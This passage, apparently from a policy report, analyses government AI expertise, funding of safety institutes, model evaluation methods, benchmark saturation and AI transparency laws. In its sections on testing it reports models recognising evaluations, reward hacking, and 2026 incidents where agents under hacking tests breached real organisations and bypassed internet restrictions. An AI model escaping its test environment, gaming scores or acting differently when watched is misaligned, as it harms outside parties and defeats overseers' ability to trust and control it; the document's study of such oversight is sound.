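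| Power over developers | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Can demand information, examine models and impose fines |
| Place in government | Technology ministry, with a direct line to the prime minister's office | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | European Commission |

The funding gap between Britain and the United States is large. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. DSIT, its parent ministry, had planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread this over the last three years of the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year in those years.

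Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in the 2026 financial year and set aside $10 million of it for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the budget of AISI, CAISI's British counterpart. IFP counts $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which would bring CAISI to nearly a fifth of AISI's budget.

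IFP estimated what the centre would need to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The estimate includes $3.5 million a year to bring experts into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and follow the field, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries. With managers, support staff, computing power and contractors, the total is $84 million. A limited version that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million. IFP consulted testing organisations and used AISI's staffing as a comparison, so this is an estimate of what a body like AISI costs and doesn't address whether a government needs one that large.

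The administration asked Congress for roughly the limited version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports a request of $28 million for the centre in 2027, up from $11 million. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In November the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

Pay limits hiring even when there is a budget. IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and allows about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. IFP says senior researchers will need higher salaries, which NIST can pay under special hiring rules. Winter and Bullock report that private pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. They also blame slow procedures and, in the EU, political pressure to balance the nationalities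 of recruits.

Britain dealt with this by making recruitment a goal in itself. Under prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, the government measured the performance of the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly by how many researchers it hired from leading AI companies. AISI's senior staff include Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI and has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

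The EU has legal powers that Britain and the United States lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand test results from the developer of a general-purpose model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission also needs staff who can tell whether the tests were any good, and the Centre for Future Generations says bureaucracy and pay limits left the AI Office with mostly junior recruits.

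### What expertise is worth under each forecast

If AI advances slowly, the benefits are mostly administrative. Ministries will still buy AI systems, and a technical team can tell them which products do what the sellers claim. Some questions on IFP's list, such as whether a foreign model contains a backdoor that makes it unsafe for a power company to use, matter at any pace of progress. Medical and banking regulators need similar help to enforce ordinary rules when a hospital or lender uses AI.

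Nobody has put a figure on these savings. IFP compares its $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which suggests the United States can afford the centre but not that the centre would pay for itself. In a slow scenario, a government that chose the full version over the limited one would waste at most $58 million a year, as long as the staff do no harm. That is a good case for calling expertise low-regret. To call it no-regret, a supporter would have to show that better purchasing and enforcement save more than the staff cost.

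In a middling scenario, where transformative AI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, early hiring lets officials learn on weaker models. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency with years of practice handling company secrets will store and analyse them more safely than one that starts during an emergency. Some of the early work would become outdated, however. IFP expects a finished set of tests to last for many years, which would let the centre move its engineers to other tasks. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people with opposed forecasts agree that AI systems will soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks. If they are right, the centre would have to keep replacing its tests.

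In a fast scenario, the experts would mainly provide early warning and advice during a crisis. They could warn a minister that a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and advise on which systems to protect first and whether to believe a company's reassurances. The benefit could be far larger than in the slow scenario, but only if the experts already had security clearances and access to the models.

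### Monitoring AI's effects on the economy

Government expertise also includes knowing what AI is doing to jobs, wages and output, but official statistics mostly record whether firms use AI. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI use every two weeks, Britain's Office for National Statistics includes it in a regular business survey, and Eurostat collects figures once a year from firms with at least ten employees.

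These surveys show how widely AI has spread, but they are a poor measure of how much work it does. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft a few emails and a firm that has replaced its call centre may both report using AI. Widespread use can still take up very little working time, as Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for American adults showed. Officials would have to combine the surveys with payroll and tax records to see which jobs are changing.

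The Centre for Future Generations describes two changes that tax officials should watch for. If firms replace workers with AI, income moves from wages to profits, which European governments often tax less heavily. And if a European company replaces its call centre with voice software from an American firm, part of the income leaves the country. A government could then lose revenue while the economy grew, just as more people needed unemployment benefits. The think tank wants governments to prepare for this while employment is still stable, because they will have fewer options in a crisis.

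Economic monitoring is close to a no-regret measure, since it is cheap and ministries use figures on wages and productivity for many other purposes. Britain's October package included £23 million for studying AI's economic effects, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, which relayed a report by Channel NewsAsia.

Economic figures such as labour market surveys would give little warning of the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, because research inside a few companies speeds up months before ordinary firms change much. The evidence about Anthropic's research speed came from METR, a private organisation. A government that wanted its own evidence would need staff who could do similar work inside the companies.

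### Where it breaks down

Hiring is slow even when ministers agree to it. Most recruits from industry have no security clearance, and the Centre for Future Generations says getting one can take 6 to 18 months. An engineer who applied in December 2026 might not be able to read secret material until mid-2028, which is later than when Lifland expects a superhuman AI researcher.

Recruits from AI companies can also go back to them. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency without having to match their salaries every year. Hiring from industry also creates a conflict of interest, since recruits may have to judge their former employers or may hope to return to them. The Centre for Future Generations recommends cooling-off periods. These would probably deter some of the people governments most want to hire, because few engineers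 will accept lower pay if they then have to wait before returning to industry.

Britain and the United States rely on the companies they examine to cooperate voluntarily. Burnham could only ask developers to be open and offer them the institute's help. In September 2026 President Trump asked American companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and in November the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would check on them. Companies may be glad to cooperate, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. But a company that dislikes a finding can delay access to its next model. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and charities could pay for some of NIST's work. This would help the centre's budget but make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

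The political risk is that a new government may change the experts' mission. The Biden administration created the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, under Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that CAISI would replace it. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". IFP says the centre's mandate moved towards national security and foreign AI.

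The centre then lost much of its leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the head of NIST would take over temporarily. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

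Critics of the move told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. AISI is also close to the head of government. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises applicants "direct lines to No. 10". The American centre has stopped publishing, which is a more worrying sign. When Burnham received AISI's warning letter, he asked for it to be published, so outsiders could compare it with his account.

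A law could make the US centre harder to remake. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in statute and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately, and the president's appointees would still run the centre.

Britain also changed its institute's purpose in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. But the government kept the institute's staff and budget. The institute has served three prime ministers, and the latest has increased its funding.

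### Whether expertise is neutral between worldviews

Supporters present technical expertise in government as something people can want whatever their forecast. In a joint statement, Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that governments should hire people to track both "the progress and diffusion of AI capabilities". Kokotajlo's group is mainly concerned with progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor with diffusion. A government could build a large team to track one and neglect the other.

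Officials look for the risks their mandate covers. NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five areas of focus in March 2026: adoption of AI across the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Its 2027 budget request adds tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. An official could do all of this work to help American companies compete without asking whether people might lose control of an AI system or whether a bank's software treats borrowers unfairly.

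AISI's warning to Burnham concerned loss of control, which suggests that its mandate fits the views of people who expect rapid progress better than those of Narayanan and Kapoor. Government recruitment may reinforce this. Engineers who have worked at OpenAI or DeepMind know the most about the newest models, but many joined because they already believed that AI would soon become very powerful. They may be right, and officials without that background might miss the danger. But a government that hires only from those companies will hear mostly one worldview. Britain's October package also gave AISI about five times as much as it gave economic research.

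One remedy is to have the experts study the questions on which the worldviews disagree. The joint statement says its writers are working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures is coming. A government could pay its own staff to collect such measurements, including how much AI speeds up research inside companies and how quickly ordinary firms change the way they work. Neither camp could then dismiss the results as relevant only to the other's question.

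### Whether capacity invites intervention

People who distrust regulation suspect that a government with AI experts will find reasons to use them. Specialists whose job is to find dangers will report some, ministers will feel pressure to respond, and the resulting rules will be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and watching them imagine nails, and they admit they cannot rule it out. They also acknowledge that governments have a long record of writing bad rules for new technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law to control home taping of music, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete.

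They reply that they expect some oversight of AI in any case, and that officials who lack expertise are more likely to choose rules that are too harsh or that burden companies without protecting anyone. To guard against overreach, they would have elected politicians supervise the agencies. They also point out that testing models and recruiting staff give officials no direct power over a company.

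That last argument is persuasive for a body like AISI, but it is hard to reconcile with the Centre for Future Generations' advice that experts need authority to be effective. A testing team that nobody has to listen to poses little threat to industry but is also less useful in an emergency. Events in 2026 do not settle the matter. The American government was poorly prepared for Mythos, yet it responded with meetings and a task force rather than harsh new rules. The better-informed British government responded to its experts by calling for international guardrails. A sceptic could take that as proof that expertise leads to regulation, while a supporter could say that the experts had found a real danger.

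Whether a government gains from listening to its experts on licensing depends heavily on the forecast. Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose that experts always recognise fast progress in time for late licensing, which reduces the damage from 80 to 45. Suppose also that they sometimes push the government into licensing by mistake, causing a loss of 20 if progress is slow and 10 if it is middling. A government that gives slow, middling and fast progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gains from listening to them if they make that mistake less than about 23% of the time. With probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, it gains even if they call for licensing every time. Someone who thinks fast progress very unlikely therefore has good reason to support the testers but object to giving them a say over licences.

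## Public investment in testing AI models

Much of a government testing body's work consists of capability evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks under controlled conditions to find out what it can do. Supporters of public funding for this work argue that a government can use the same laboratory, staff and standards to check everyday products if AI advances slowly and to warn of severe danger if it advances fast. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work serves both purposes and how long the tests stay useful.

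### How an evaluation works

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, the non-profit that investigated Anthropic's research speed, explains in unusual detail how it measures the length of task that a model can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

1. **Choose a skill or danger.** METR wants to know whether AI could carry out long technical projects alone, so most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
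2. **Build tasks.** Each task has to make sense on its own and have a result that a computer can check.
3. **Measure people.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. It averages the times of those who succeed.
4. **Run the model.** Testers connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this software on a small practice set. The model then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all.
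5. **Check the runs.** Programs and human reviewers look for "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring.
6. **Report a finding.** The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

To turn the results into one number, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". Clark reported that in METR's original study the 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks that take ten hours.

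A forecaster can use a numerical test result, but a minister can't do much with it. If testers report that a model can break into the control systems that water companies use, the minister knows whom to contact. Whoever pays for an evaluation should therefore decide beforehand which results would change a decision.

### Danger and reliability

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find out whether a model can do something at all, even unreliably. A model that breaks into a protected network in one attempt out of twenty is too unreliable to sell as a security product, but an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts with it has a 64% chance of getting in. Testers therefore give the model good tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, as a determined criminal would. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because another tester with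 better tools might still succeed.

Reliability tests measure how often a system fails when ordinary people use it for an ordinary job. A hospital might want software that misreads fewer than one prescription in a hundred. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need about 300 independent cases without an error. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Its suite is one of the best-known measures of advanced AI, but it can't show whether software is reliable enough for the hospital.

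The two kinds of testing also need different people, places and timing:

| | Reliability in ordinary use | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The product on sale | The newest model, if possible before release |
| Tasks | Typical cases from a hospital, tax office or school | Difficult tasks, some based on secret knowledge |
| Comparison | Existing staff or cheaper software | An expert, or a novice working without AI |
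| Deadline | Before a purchase and after each update | Within days of a new model |
| Location | An ordinary office | A secure site cut off from the internet |

### How much the two purposes share

Few tasks can serve both purposes, but some cybersecurity tests can, because banks and power companies need them however fast AI advances. The skills overlap more than the tasks do. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) is a set of realistic healthcare tasks for AI agents. Before adding a task, the benchmark's designers run several leading models on it and check the transcripts for unintended shortcuts and questions with more than one reasonable answer. METR's reviewers do much the same work, so someone trained to test AI on hospital software could move to testing for danger fairly easily.

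Testers can also share software. In January 2026 METR, an American charity, moved from its own system for running evaluations to Inspect, free software from Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute (METR, 2026).

Tests can remain useful after models have mastered them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes hard tests that models at first pass less than 10% of the time. Once models have mastered them, developers expect pass rates near 100% and use the tests to check that new versions haven't become worse. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found further uses for CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. After the best agents stopped improving on it, researchers studied the records and found 15 faulty tasks and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. They could also compare agents on cost and consistency. But they warn that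 such tests are a poor guide to how much an agent helps the person working with it, which is often what a ministry most wants to know before buying.

The dual-purpose argument is therefore about half right. Suppose half the budget of the hypothetical £100 million laboratory goes on secure sites and secret tasks that no purchasing officer can use. Under slow progress, the laboratory might then save £40 million instead of £80 million, which would raise its loss from £20 million to £60 million. That is still small beside the £5 billion of damage it might prevent under fast progress. The laboratory would be a low-regret measure, provided the government paid for tests of ordinary use deliberately and didn't expect them to emerge from work on weapons. Winter and Bullock point out that secure testing takes years to establish, so a government can't leave that half until later, even though it has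 fewer everyday uses.

### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is "saturated" when the best models solve nearly every solvable task, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to law, was a useful test of leading models for about four years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, while leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score higher without cheating.

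Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, saturated about 14 months after launching it. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had released the corrected set only that June, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

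Errors and leaks can make a benchmark useless before models master it. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that companies had used to advertise their models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a flawless programmer might have scored only 84%. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports that an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents found flawed checks in seven, and that weak checks on SWE-bench let wrong solutions pass.

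In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks in its test suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated.

Saturation affects METR's measurements differently, because METR can only estimate a model's horizon by finding some tasks it solves and harder ones it doesn't. It first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed this to 8 or 20 hours. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' results by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026),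 who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A government could read that range as less than a day's work or more than a week's. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Why upkeep is the main cost

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a simple model of why benchmark scores lose meaning. In it, an AI system's score is s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic error (such as the advantage gained from leaked questions), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Halving B quadruples the variance of the noise term ε/B.

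A task contributes most to B when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. Testers learn nothing from a task that every model solves or every model fails. So B falls as models improve, even if the test doesn't change, and testers have to keep writing harder tasks to restore it.

Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than prove, that the cost of writing a task rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. They support this assumption with pay data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform that would gain if AI companies and governments spent more on experts.

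People are also the larger expense in METR's testing, even though its tasks are longer and cost more to run than HealthAgentBench's. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of thirty such tasks would cost at least $720,000 in wages, not counting the work of designing and checking the tasks. By comparison, HealthAgentBench cost between about $120 and $354 to run once with the three agents that gave the best value. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for several weeks.

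AI can't yet take over writing the tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that one task was to design a new evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful.

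Tests for AI models soon become obsolete, but a testing laboratory's staff, software and habit of checking tasks carefully last much longer. A steady annual budget is therefore more useful than a large opening grant.

Upkeep should also cost less if progress is slow, because models will take longer to master each test. A laboratory can wait to commission harder tasks until the best models near the top score on its existing tests. Part of its spending then depends on the pace of AI progress, which limits the loss if AI improves less than expected. However, the laboratory has to keep its key staff on the payroll even when progress is slow, because they are hard to replace.

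Published test questions become less useful sooner, since developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret and publishing the procedures. Sarma and colleagues suggest tests with new questions every month, tests that generate their tasks as they run, and strict limits on who can see the rest. But outsiders can't find the errors in a test they can't read. Many public benchmarks turned out to be faulty, so a secret one needs independent reviewers at least as much as a public one does.

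### What a score proves

A model may be able to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models records from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well be better.

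A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can do so, even if it recognized the test. Failure or good behavior is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently when it judges that the situation is real. Testers can therefore be more confident when they report that a model has a dangerous skill than when they report that it is safe.

A second gap is between test scores and performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. But agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, a difference that a single score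 would not show.

Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. He found that AI reached 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap was predictable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and researchers had estimated that an expert who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a computer check it.

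The gap between test results and real-world performance is probably smaller for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of office or research work. A computer can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, as it can check answers in coding and mathematics, where training has brought the fastest gains. It may take months to find out whether a research idea is good. METR's chart is therefore likely to mislead people who read it as a forecast of when AI will do most jobs, but there is a better case for reading a hacking test as a warning about hackers.

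Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A government that writes a time horizon into an "if-then" rule should check how much progress each step on the scale represents before choosing the number.

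### When testing causes harm

In 2026, AI models under test reached real systems outside their test environments. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports several such incidents that year. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

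Some testing then stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills. In September, after another agent bypassed internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses were probably prudent, but they interrupted the measurement of hacking ability just after models had hacked real targets.

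These events weaken the low-regret case for public testing, which assumes that a government can hardly lose more than the laboratory's budget. A government laboratory that made the same mistakes when testing the same models could damage a hospital or a foreign company, at a cost its budget did not include. The risk is concentrated in tests of hacking and of agents that act alone. HealthAgentBench switched off web tools and let agents connect only to the service that runs the model, which is easy when the task is to work with medical records.

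Stricter isolation makes hacking tests less dangerous, but it also makes the exercise look more like a test, which may change how the model behaves. Testers can build realistic copies of company networks, disconnected from the real ones, and have someone outside the team check the barriers before each run. Both precautions take money and time and should be in the budget from the start.

### Who pays, and what that does to independence

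Developers know the most about their own models, and outsiders have figures on OpenAI's real research tasks only because OpenAI published them. But developers choose what to measure and what to release, and they also pay for tests that look independent. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to many of the problems, which Epoch had not disclosed when it first published the benchmark. This damaged trust in the scores, whether or not anyone cheated.

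Private funding also falls short of what the public needs. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company that makes a benchmark receives only part of the benchmark's value to society. If it receives a fifth, it has no reason to spend another pound on accuracy unless that pound brings society at least five pounds of value. This is the usual economic argument for public funding, and it applies under any forecast in which people rely on AI test results.

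Charitable donors can support testers who work for neither governments nor companies. The sums are modest. In late 2025, for instance, METR (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of its main 2026 programmes, a small fraction of AISI's budget. Donors who care most about catastrophe may also neglect ordinary reliability, though Kapoor, who doubts the forecasts of fast AI progress, praised METR's November judgement tasks.

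Donors can't buy testers access to AI companies. METR needed Anthropic's permission to spend 11 weeks inside the company, and Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Government testers in Britain and the United States also need the companies' consent, and political leaders can change their instructions. Sarma and colleagues recommend spreading the work among universities, charities and governments, so that no single funder can end it. Public money can pay for test tasks and free software that all of them use, as it did for the Inspect software.

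## Rules that make AI developers publish safety information

A company that tests its AI model for dangerous skills learns things that its customers, outside researchers and governments cannot see. A transparency rule makes the company publish some of this. Winter and Bullock expect such rules to cost companies little. How much the rules help depends on what they require and on who reads what is published.

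### What the four regimes require

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, the first American law written for the most capable AI models. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a company has four main duties besides reporting serious incidents:

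- **Publish a safety framework and follow it.** This is the company's written policy on how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use.
- **Publish a report with each new model.** The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
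- **Send the state confidential summaries** of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- **Avoid false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk or about how well the company follows its framework.

A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain the kind of information they removed and keep the originals for five years. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company ignores its own framework.

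New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 closely follow California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its planned fines by 90%. But New York gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois added an annual audit by an independent firm. According to Greenberg Traurig, the audited company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

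The European Union relies more on private reports to regulators. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it give the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers who don't sign must comply with the Act another way.

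| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each model | Safety protocols | Framework, model reports and redacted audit | Summaries, where needed |
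| Independent check | Company describes its use of outsiders | No compulsory audit | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate figure for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Begins 1 January 2027 | Begins 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

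In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules bind developers. Large companies will probably prepare one set of documents for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. In the United States, the lawsuit and the bad publicity are a bigger threat than the fine.

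### From a published document to changed conduct

Publishing safety information makes an AI model safer only if somebody reads it, understands it and notices what is missing. That person then has to reach customers, journalists or officials who can put pressure on the company, and the company has to find it easier to change than to resist.

AI companies publish a good deal of safety information voluntarily, but unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored 83% and the average was 53%. On protecting their models from theft, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have good security that it hasn't disclosed, but customers and ministers can't tell whether it does.

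*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of this fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated how much risk they would tolerate or which capabilities would make them pause development. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% just by copying the best practices already in the others' frameworks.

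All of these studies describe the period before SB 53 took effect. They show that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps, which is a reason for a rule, but they cannot show whether a rule would close them.

There is some evidence that outsiders read the documents closely. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework promised special safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released a model at that risk level without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The group could compare the promise with the release only because the promise was public, but it could not settle the argument because it could not see what OpenAI had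 done internally.

Published statements can also be used in lawsuits. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state used OpenAI's disclosures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the company's assurances of strict control with evidence that it missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has, and that it had been open about the incidents.

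California's lawsuit against OpenAI is weaker evidence for transparency laws than it looks. The state's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, which were law long before SB 53. Officials also got the most striking number by asking for it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, then told investigators there had been more than 80. Because the lawsuit relies on what OpenAI disclosed, it may also lead other companies to disclose less, which is a good argument for making publication compulsory.

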